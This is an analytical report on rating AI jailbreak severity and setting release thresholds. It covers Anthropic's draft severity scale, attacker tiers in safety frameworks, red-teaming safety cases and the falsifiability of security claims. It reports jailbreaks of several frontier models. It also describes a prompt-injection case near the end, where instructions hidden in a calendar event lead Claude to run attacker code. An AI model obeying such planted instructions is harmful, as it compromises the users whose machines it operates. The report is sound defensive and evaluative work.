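Outside reviewers didn't settle how serious the jailbreak was. CNAS wrote on 26 June that its severity remained contested. According to Anthropic's documentation, which CNAS cited, the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer tasks within days. The commentator mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, doubted that the concern about the model's cyber capabilities was well founded. FAR.AI tried 1,500 candidate jailbreaks in July and found none that was universal, but Anthropic had added the new filter by then.

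Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributes only the general judgement to CAISI.

Much of this disagreement was about how to grade the jailbreak, not about what had happened. The jailbreak got past the safeguards, but Anthropic's evidence indicated that it gave an attacker no benefit, so the grade depended on which of these a reviewer considered.

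### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional band.

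| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Nothing new, which ends the scoring at CJS-0 | Work at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth: on how many offensive tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets, tasks or types of attack |
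| Ease of weaponization: how much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

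Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who are already experts in computer security, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that gives many wrong answers also scores lower for capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

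*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

A grader may raise the provisional band but can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a weakness with no quick fix, a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others, and an output that is dangerous by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

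Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used in many Java programs (Log4j), illustrates the capability axis. It became public in December 2021, and NIST gave it a CVSS score of 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024, *Log4Shell*). Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, which would make the jailbreak severe. If a present-day model did the same, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The CVSS base score would still be 10, because it rates the flaw rather than what a jailbreak adds.

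In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed an industry rating for jailbreak severity. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the rating to CVSS and lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. These closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. The proposal also moves work on severity ratings from Anthropic and its partners to an industry body.

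CNAS had suggested four axes before Anthropic published its draft. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match the draft's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, describes whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, which matters because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do much more than answer one question.

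### What adding the scores assumes

The criticism of the CVSS formula also applies to the CJS scale, because a score of 2 for breadth and a score of 2 for discoverability are both only positions in an order. Anthropic calls the levels "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests a defence of adding them. Suppose that the risk *R* from a jailbreak is the product of its capability gain *G*, breadth *B*, ease *E* and discoverability *D*. Then

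$$\log R = \log G + \log B + \log E + \log D ,$$

so the sum is a sensible measure if each score is the logarithm of its factor.

This works only if one more point multiplies the risk by the same amount on every axis, and Anthropic offers no evidence that it does. An invented scale, with each axis running from 0 to 4, shows what can go wrong:

| | Narrow expert jailbreak | Popular trick |
|---|---|---|
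| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| **Sum** | **5** | **11** |
| Relative risk if every point triples it | 243 | 177,147 |
| Relative risk if a point of capability gain multiplies it by 10 and any other point doubles it | 20,000 | 10,240 |

The popular trick has the higher sum under either assumption, but under the last one the narrow jailbreak is about twice as dangerous. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how much more harm an expert-level attack does than an ordinary one, which the scoring doesn't measure.

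Two features of Anthropic's draft limit the errors that come from adding up the axes. First, scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. Otherwise, a public, easy and broad jailbreak that produces nothing useful could get a high total from the other three axes. Second, graders can raise the band. The draft gives a narrow jailbreak that reveals an unknown critical flaw as one example of when to do this, so a grader could move the first jailbreak in the table up.

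No one may lower a severity band, so a band that is too high stays too high. The rule makes sense as protection against a developer who wants to play down a failure, but a developer under pressure can get around it by giving lower scores on the axes in the first place. And if the sum overrates easy, well-known tricks, developers will spend time on them that they could have spent on rarer and worse ones.

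*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades attacks on AI agents by the worst action the agent took, on a scale with L6 at the top. The grade depends on factors such as whether the action needed special privileges, crossed into data outside the task or was irreversible. Certain chains of escalating actions go straight to L6, such as sending private content to an outside address and then deleting the record of having sent it. Taking the maximum only requires ranking the actions, so it avoids the problem with addition. The grades also revealed that one defence with an attack success rate of zero had still let an agent leak data from outside its task. But the maximum doesn't reflect how often or how widely an attack works, which is what Anthropic's breadth axis is for.

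*CyberDualEval* (2026) rates on four levels how little work remains to turn a model's answer into a working attack, and excludes the seriousness of the underlying flaw from that rating. Two answers about the same critical flaw can therefore get different ratings if one is a rough proof of concept and the other is nearly ready to use. Nguyen and colleagues warn that combining several factors into one indicator can hide what each contributes, and recommend reporting them separately. Publishing the four axis scores next to the CJS band would take little extra work, and would let readers weight the scores differently if they think capability gain matters more than the sum implies.

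A CJS band also can't be used as the harm per success in an expected-loss calculation. The band already includes ease and discoverability, which affect how many people attack and how often they succeed, so multiplying it by the number of attempts and the success rate would count those factors twice. The band also leaves out what the model is connected to, as Resilient Cyber points out.

### A baseline set by other models

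Measuring capability gain against existing tools is reasonable when a government is deciding whether to withdraw a model. If attackers can get the same answers from five other products, withdrawing one hardly hinders them. Clymer and colleagues similarly subtracted the risk without an AI assistant from the risk with one.

The comparison understates severity when several developers use one another as the baseline. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same month, and testers jailbreak all three into finding a kind of flaw that no earlier tool could find. If each company compares its model with the other two, all three jailbreaks have a capability gain of zero and are rated CJS-0, even though the three releases together gave attackers a new capability.

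The result also depends on whether the baseline includes what other models do only when jailbroken. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and subtitled *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest ...". If jailbroken rivals count as existing tools, the developer with the weakest safeguards lowers the severity scores of every other developer's failures. Anthropic used a stricter comparison in June, when it said that other models could find the flaws without a jailbreak. Counting only what other models do without a jailbreak, and fixing the baseline at a date before the current round of releases, would remove most of the problem.

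A fair comparison must also account for effort. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, but not how many attempts those models needed. If one model finds a flaw on the first try and another needs 200 tries with an expert sorting the results, the first gives an attacker a real advantage. Anthropic's framework allows for this in principle. As Mitchell describes it, a jailbreak can count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task requires.

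By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak produced about zero capability gain, so it would probably be scored CJS-0 unless someone used the option to raise the score. That score is defensible for deciding whether to recall the model, but it doesn't mean that the safeguards worked. The technique still got past a filter that should have stopped it, and the same gap could matter more in a later, more capable model. Anyone who reports a CJS-0 band should therefore also state which blocked behaviour the jailbreak released, the date, and the tools used for comparison.

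### Lower scores for secret jailbreaks

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but full points once it is public. On the invented scale above, publication would raise the narrow expert jailbreak from 5 points to 9, with no change to the model or the technique.

For deciding how fast to respond, this is sensible. A prompt that thousands of people are already pasting into a chatbot needs attention sooner than one that three researchers know about. The trouble is that secrecy doesn't stop other people from finding the same thing. Suppose 50 groups are looking for jailbreaks, and each independently has a 5% chance of finding this one within a month. The chance that at least one of them does is

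$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\% .$$

Independent discovery can be quick. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April 2026. The draft partly accounts for this by giving full points to a technique that is very easy to find, even if nobody has published it. But a confidential jailbreak that a competent team could find in a few days might still score zero, because the draft's lowest level covers both techniques that take months to find and techniques that few people know.

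A developer could test this by giving a second team, which hasn't seen the report, a fixed number of hours to break the same safeguard. If the team succeeds, the jailbreak shouldn't get a low score just because it is secret. Laboratories that test smart cards under the Common Criteria give separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it once somebody has worked it out. A jailbreak could likewise have two bands, one for present conditions and one that assumes the technique has leaked. If it rates CJS-1 now but would rate CJS-3 after a leak, the developer has a good reason to fix the weakness while it is still secret.

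The axis also gives developers a reason to want researchers to keep jailbreaks secret, because publishing a jailbreak raises its severity score. This incentive would be weaker under a rule that a leak must never lower the priority of a fix and secrecy must never delay one indefinitely. How researchers should disclose jailbreaks is a separate question.

### Developers who grade their own failures

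A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low score, which may spare it bad publicity, an urgent repair or a recall. Resilient Cyber compares this with software companies that maintain their own vulnerability scores, and argues that an independent body should own the scale. It recommends OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a competing AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author, a founding member of that project, discloses the connection. Anthropic is also represented among the founding members, so the two efforts aren't entirely separate.

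Researchers who report jailbreaks describe the same conflict of interest. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on FAR.AI's experience of testing models for many leading developers. He reports that developers listen, but that they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so this is a participant's account, but FAR.AI has unusually good access.

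Developers have a reasonable case for taking part in the grading. Within hours, they can run the model without its safeguards to see what a jailbreak released and search their logs for other people who used it. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. Waiting for an outside panel before starting a repair would make little sense.

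Researchers who report attacks in the hope of a reward or attention also benefit from a high score. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that pays for reported jailbreaks, uses published checklists to limit disputes. Researchers can check a model's response against the list before submitting it, and for some kinds of content the programme accepts responses that reach 70%. 0DIN also scores the severity of each technique from 0 to 10. Checklists make grading more consistent, but a response can contain the expected items and still be wrong.

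CNAS proposes that the government grade the severity of attacks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry before scoring it. That would have helped in June, when the main evidence that other models could do the same came from the company under investigation. But government graders wouldn't always be neutral. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government had already imposed the restriction, so a low score would have shown that it had overreacted.

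The simplest check is to have two parties with different interests score the same jailbreak separately on each axis and publish their scores before discussing them. In the June dispute, this would probably have shown whether the government and Anthropic disagreed about capability gain, breadth or something else. But graders can agree and still be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, a panel of leading AI models largely agreed on the order of severity, but they all missed attacks that escalate over several steps, which a fixed calculation from the record of the agent's actions caught.

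## Deployment requirements that name an attacker

Severity bands help a developer respond to a single jailbreak of a released model. Before release, the developer has to decide whether the safeguards as a whole are good enough, and that depends on which attackers they are supposed to stop.

### Three rules for a release decision

Suppose testers have measured *p*ᵢ, the success rate of the best attack they found for each tier *i*. A developer could release the system only if it meets one of these conditions:

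$$\begin{aligned}
\text{worst-case gate:} &\quad \max_i\, p_i \le \tau \\
\text{tier thresholds:} &\quad p_i \le \tau_i \ \text{ for every tier in scope} \\
\text{loss ceiling:} &\quad N\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,h_i \le L_{\max}
\end{aligned}$$

Here τ is one limit for all attackers, τᵢ is a separate limit for each tier, and *L*ₘₐₓ is the largest expected yearly loss the developer will accept. The other symbols are the number of attempts, the tier weights and the harm per success from the expected-loss formula.

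| Rule | What the developer must know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case gate | The strongest attacker's success rate | Blocks almost every system, or passes one because the testers' attacks were weak |
| Tier thresholds | Each tier's success rate, and a defensible limit for each | Ignores any tier left out of scope, and any growth in the number of attacks |
| Loss ceiling | Each tier's success rate, the number of attempts and the harm per success | Depends on forecasts that the developer can adjust until the system passes |

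The rules can disagree about the same system. Take a hosted assistant with these invented figures:

| Tier | Attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-box | 10,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $0.1 million |
| Black-box | 500 | 20% | $10,000 | $1 million |
| White-box, with stolen weights | 3 | 100% | $1 million | $3 million |

The assistant fails a worst-case gate set at 50%. It passes tier thresholds of 2% for no-box and 25% for black-box attackers, with stolen weights out of scope. It also passes a loss ceiling of $5 million, since the total loss is $4.1 million. But a fourth white-box attempt would raise the total to $5.1 million and make it fail, and nobody can forecast the number of such attempts that precisely.

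The worst-case gate is attractive mainly because it needs no forecast, but its main weakness is that so few systems could pass it. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a rule against releasing any model that has one would have blocked them all. Developers would probably respond by narrowing the threat model until their systems passed. The US government came close to applying such a gate when it restricted Claude Fable 5 over a single jailbreak.

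Tier thresholds avoid this, but they limit only the success rate of attacks, so the number of successful attacks can still grow. If black-box attempts on the assistant rose from 500 to 5,000 a year, the assistant would still pass with a 20% success rate, but the expected loss from that tier would rise from $1 million to $10 million. The thresholds also don't cover stolen weights, which account for 73% of the expected loss in the example.

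A threshold also means little unless the testers are at least as good as the attackers in the tier. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* acknowledges that the company may in future face attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests, including its bug bounty, can simulate. Anthropic therefore set out to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants together. In October 2026, it declared that goal met for its filters against chemical and biological weapons. That raises the standard of testing, but doing as well as several hundred bounty hunters doesn't show that the method matches a state's team.

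Of the three rules, only the loss ceiling accounts for how often attackers try and what they do when they succeed. But it also lets good results in one tier make up for total failure in another, as with the stolen weights here. A sensible compromise is to set thresholds for the tiers that testers can measure and use the loss calculation to check whether the omitted tiers could matter more than the included ones.

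### Which attackers the frameworks name

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe when a model needs stronger safeguards. These frameworks come closest to tier thresholds because they usually name the attackers, but they use words instead of numbers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most explicit about attackers. Version 3.4, in force since July, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once a model reaches certain capabilities. The attackers in scope become stronger as the capabilities grow:

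| What the model can do | Attackers that the argument must cover |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known types of chemical or biological weapon | "individual users and relatively small teams" |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Any users, "including those backed by top-tier states", and insiders up to the chief executive |

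The policy gives some numbers, such as the millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that a well-resourced team might have, but it sets no maximum attack success rate and no limit on expected harm. For the weapons in the first row, it calls for safeguards that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a jailbreak that works 60% of the time for a week counts as reliable and sustained.

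These are also recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For known types of weapon, the company itself plans to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also expects to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it. The original policy was stricter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

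Anthropic has also stated which attackers it leaves out. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from its ASL-3 security standard, which it used to protect models with dangerous biological knowledge from theft. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model. Naming the excluded attackers lets outsiders examine this argument. One weakness is that a single thief could publish the weights, which would give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

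OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas. The "high" threshold in that area covers helping "novice" actors, people with a basic technical background, create known threats. The "critical" threshold includes helping experts create new ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the basis of its approach when it published a companion document on European and Californian law.

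OpenAI is more cautious about capabilities. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. It counted that doubt against the model, as a cautious rule should. A similarly cautious rule for safeguards would require the developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that a named attacker can't get past them.

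Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, also defined its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the help a model gives to attackers with limited resources, but set no maximum attack success rate. The company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends justifying a release with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use. The argument can be that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that it has the capability but safeguards keep attackers from using it.

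The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to specify which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. Safeguards against misuse must be robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, but the code doesn't define "robust enough" as a success rate. It also calls for companies to define measurable "risk tiers", but these are mainly levels of model capability rather than types of attacker, so a company can comply without reporting a result for each attacker tier.

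### Turning a policy into something testable

AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for getting from such wording to a decision:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers considered and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers from reaching the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
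3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering it or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The first step would turn a policy that forbids cyberattacks into a requirement that the safeguards stop users from carrying them out with the model. To be a threshold, that requirement must also specify the attacker, the budget and the acceptable success rate. The principles also exclude protection against model theft, so a developer who follows them still needs a separate argument about attackers with stolen weights.

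The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives similar advice for cyberattacks. It recommends that companies describe the sequence of steps an attacker must take and state the main assumptions behind that description. A reader can then see which step the safeguards are supposed to block.

### From red teamers' hours to yearly harm

The 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which AISI worked on with outside researchers, is a full example of the loss ceiling. In it, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year.

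1. **Choose the attacker.** The safety case covers novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means more than two weeks of work towards causing large-scale harm.
2. **Write the requests.** Experts compile a set of harmful questions representing what such a person would need to ask.
3. **Attack the safeguards.** Paid testers and bounty hunters try to get the questions answered. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unprotected model. The result for each tester is a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given time.
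4. **Add the time lost to bans.** Banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer therefore only tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds the time a replacement would take. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.
5. **Estimate the attacker's chance of success.** A model of attackers' behaviour converts the extra time into a lower chance of completing an attempt.
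6. **Calculate the yearly harm.** The developer averages over how long attackers persist, multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success, and subtracts the harm expected without the assistant.
7. **Decide, and keep testing.** The developer releases the assistant only if the result is below the limit. If later tests predict that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

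The fifth step uses this equation:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker would make *Q* requests per day to an unprotected assistant, so *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days. Getting past safeguards for those requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) days. An attacker with *r* answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but safeguards delay getting those answers by *E*(*r*) days.

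Suppose the safeguards double the time that any attempt takes. With other invented inputs, the chances of success are:

| When the attacker gives up | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 40 days | 60% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| After 80 days | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| After 160 days | 10% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| **Average** | | **0.82%** | **5.0%** | **1.5%** |

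With 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the unprotected assistant adds $41.8 million of expected harm a year, and the protected one adds $6.8 million. If the limit is $10 million, the developer can release the protected assistant.

That decision isn't robust, because it can change even when the safeguards are equally good. With 150 attempts instead of 100, the added harm is $10.2 million, which exceeds the limit. The result is the same with 100 attempts if 30% of attackers persist for 160 days and 40% for only 40 days.

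Of the seven inputs to the model, red teaming measures only *E*(*r*). Experts estimate four others by judgement: the number of attempts, how long attackers persist, the damage per success and the chance of success without AI. They estimate the remaining two, *Q* and the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, with help from capability tests. Even *E*(*r*) involves some judgement, because testers can't legally try every way of getting a new account and the developer has to extend the curves beyond the time tested. Experts also judge whether the requests are representative, and somebody has to translate a phrase such as "high risk" into a limit in dollars or deaths.

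Clymer and colleagues try to make the test err on the side of caution. The testers should be more skilled than novices, earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer. Testers may attempt the easiest requests first, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. The test also has to avoid giving testers an unrealistic advantage. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request within minutes, before the daily update that would block it. A real attacker could use only a few answers a day, so the test also runs the update after every three fulfilled requests.

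However, cautious inputs don't account for attackers whom the risk model leaves out. The safety case includes the claim, supported by expert assessment, that the assistant can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices. If the assistant could also help a well-funded group, the calculation would omit that harm, however carefully the developer had tested the safeguards. The method is also hard to apply when there are many routes to harm, because no manageable set of requests can represent them all.

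Another claim in the argument is that the safeguards stay in place after release, and a recent failure at Anthropic shows why this claim needs its own evidence. The company's filters against biological weapons didn't run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Red teamers attacking the public product wouldn't have found this. A deployment requirement should therefore list every route by which people, including staff and contractors, can reach the model, and require a check that the safeguards are running on each.

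### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as a floor

A developer can skip most of these estimates if the system fails against attackers everyone agrees it should stop. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard, sets a requirement of this kind for weapons of mass casualty and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues define it by a list of common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. To meet the standard, a model's safeguards must ensure that no "known or readily discoverable" example of these techniques or combinations can reliably get usable help from the model.

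Like the leaderboard's tests, the standard includes only static attacks, which don't adapt to the target's replies. It therefore covers people who assemble jailbreaks from known parts and try them one after another. In a tiered report, they are black-box attackers with little skill at adapting.

Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards. The test counts a jailbreak only if it works on more than 75% of the 72 requests in one field. A jailbreak that really works half the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing that threshold by luck. The automated scorers also rarely count a failed attempt as a success, with a false alarm rate of 2.3%. Developers can block these attacks with publicly described methods that several companies already use, so a company that fails can't claim that no defence exists. When FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it found universal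 jailbreaks of this kind in both.

Passing shows much less. Timm and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee a secure model, and they tested only ordinary chats, not models working as agents. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 among 1,500 candidates, but AISI's testers had found one within six hours in April, according to CNAS. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before FAR.AI's tests, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, passing a test of static attacks can't replace testing by skilled people.

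The standard would work best as the first of several checks. A model that fails would need better safeguards before release, and one that passes would go on to tests against stronger attackers. If a regulator adopted the standard, "reliably" would need a numerical threshold, because under the leaderboard's 75% rule a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests in every field doesn't count as universal. The list would also need regular changes, preferably including some techniques that developers haven't seen, because a developer could train a model to refuse the published combinations without making it much harder to jailbreak in other ways. FAR.AI plans to update the standard periodically.

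### Evidence that such rules improve decisions

The argument for naming attackers is reasonable, but neither the AI Security Institute (AISI) nor Clymer and colleagues offer evidence that it has led to better release decisions than a worst-case gate. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds would make decisions more transparent, but it gives no example of a developer using one and avoiding a mistake. Clymer and colleagues' safety case demonstrates a calculation for a hypothetical company. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, but it assessed their commitments, not how their decisions turned out.

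In FAR.AI's results, the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 for Grok 4.3 to 0 for Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed similar or rose. A separate limit for each field would have revealed this uneven change, which a single pass-or-fail result would have hidden. But the standard came out after both models, so it can't have influenced either release.

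It is easier to show that the rules give different answers than to show which answer is better. A rule against deploying any system with a universal jailbreak would have blocked every system that AISI tested. Whether that would have been the right result depends on whether the benefits of releasing those systems when the companies did outweighed the misuse. The misuse is hard to count, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a company had held a model back.

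Researchers could partly test the three rules on past models. They would fix each rule's limits, use the safeguard results available at each model's release to determine which models each rule would have blocked, and compare those lists with the misuse that providers later found in their logs. Several providers would need to share their records, and the test would provide little evidence about catastrophic attacks, which are too rare for such a comparison. But it could show whether tier thresholds identify the models that criminals later misuse for fraud and ordinary cybercrime.

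## Whether a tiered claim can be proved wrong

If a developer says that a system withstands a particular attacker, others can test the claim by trying the attack. Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that much security advice offers no such test. A tiered report makes more definite claims than a single number does, but it also gives the developer more boundaries to redraw after an attack succeeds.

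### What an observation can settle

Herley starts by observing that a break-in shows a system was insecure, but the absence of one doesn't show that the system is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the claim that somebody will guess the password, because the claim sets no deadline.

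One successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is enough to keep a system secure. Nothing can refute the claim that a measure is necessary, because that would require observing that a system without it is secure, which nobody can do. New attacks can therefore give defenders reason to add measures to their list, but no observation can justify removing one as unnecessary.

Claims of improvement are also hard to prove wrong. Suppose people who change their passwords regularly suffer as many break-ins as people who don't. A supporter of the advice can reply that the measure matters only when something else fails, or that attackers are using an easier method for now. The attack may also be too rare for the difference to show. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would have to follow millions of users for several years to detect a difference.

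Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference counts against the measure. The conditions must be specific. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough.

By this standard, the claim that a system withstands a given tier of attacker is a good one, since a single successful attack from that tier would disprove it. The strict view does worse if it becomes a rule that no product is safe unless it withstands a white-box attacker, because years of harmless use wouldn't count against that rule. The rule may still be sound advice, but experience can't show when it is too demanding.

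The definition of a tier also contains assumptions about attackers, and a developer is more likely to discover that it underestimated them than that it overestimated them. If a developer assumes that outsiders can't get the model's weights, a theft exposes the mistake. But if it assumes that attackers will spend 500 hours of computing and none ever does, nothing exposes the mistake, and it can persist indefinitely.

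### Three claims compared

The claim "robust accuracy is 40%" has to mean "at least 40%", because an attack can show that the true figure is lower but never that it is higher. The claim also needs a threat model. Without one, as Carlini and colleagues put it, a defence is "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". An attacker who may do anything can refute the claim by swapping one picture for another, while a developer who decides afterwards which attacks count can reject any refutation. In a neighbouring field, *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* examined 24 security claims about cryptographic keys made from biological data and found none fully supported, often because the claim came with no model of the attacker.

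Athalye and colleagues offer a template for robustness claims that includes the accuracy, the largest permitted change to the image and the attacker's access. They also refuted a claim of this form. Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack when combined with training on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues kept to the same limit on changes and reduced the accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for a model with similar training and no encoding. The developers' own results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because images prepared on a different model had lowered accuracy to 67%. That is lower than under the white-box attack, which violates the nesting rule.

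**"The model resists black-box attackers with 1,000 queries."** One better attack can refute this claim too, if "resists" is defined numerically. Suppose it means that the best attack succeeds on at most 5% of harmful requests, and a tester tries a new attack on 200 fresh requests. If the attack's true success rate were exactly 5%, it would succeed 16 or more times in only about 4% of such tests, so 16 successes is a reasonable threshold for rejecting the claim. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would meet that threshold about 86% of the time.

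But if many teams try, one may reach 16 by luck. With ten teams and a true rate of exactly 5%, the chance that at least one does is more than a third. Requiring the same team to repeat the result on a second set of requests cuts that chance to about 2%.

No attack can refute the claim that "the risk is low", because the claim allows for some attacks to succeed. Only data on how often attackers try and how much harm they do could count against it, and only if "low" has a definite meaning, such as less than $5 million of harm a year.

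Claims about rare disasters are harder still to test. Suppose a developer claims that attackers will cause a catastrophe at most once in 100 years. A catastrophe in the first year would be strong evidence against the claim, but a year without one would barely support it. Even if the true rate were once in ten years, there would be a 90% chance of no catastrophe in any given year. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 30 years without a catastrophe, which is longer than the system would be in use.

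Risk estimates still have value. Herley answers the common objection that nobody knows the probabilities by arguing that people who rely on unrefutable claims also end up judging which assumptions sound plausible. A risk estimate at least states those assumptions explicitly.

### How a claim escapes

The most obvious way to keep a tiered claim from being proved wrong is to declare a successful attacker out of scope. In early 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, which let Anthropic's Claude use programs on a person's computer. An attacker could hide instructions in a calendar event. If the user then asked Claude to check the calendar and "take care of it", Claude could run the attacker's code with full access to the machine. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum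 severity score of 10. Anthropic declined to act, saying that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

That reply is legitimate only if the company had already published the limit, which the reply alone doesn't show. Otherwise, the company is using it to avoid being proved wrong. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't break the defence, although it may show that the defence has little practical use.

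A contest for a new encryption standard in the late 1990s shows how a limit stated in advance should work. The designers of a cipher called DFC offered a proof that it resisted certain attacks under a stated mathematical model. Other researchers then attacked weakened versions of DFC in a way the model did not cover. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, the designers conceded that this kind of proof is "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that theirs still added some security. Anyone could check that the attack lay outside the model, because the designers had stated the model beforehand.

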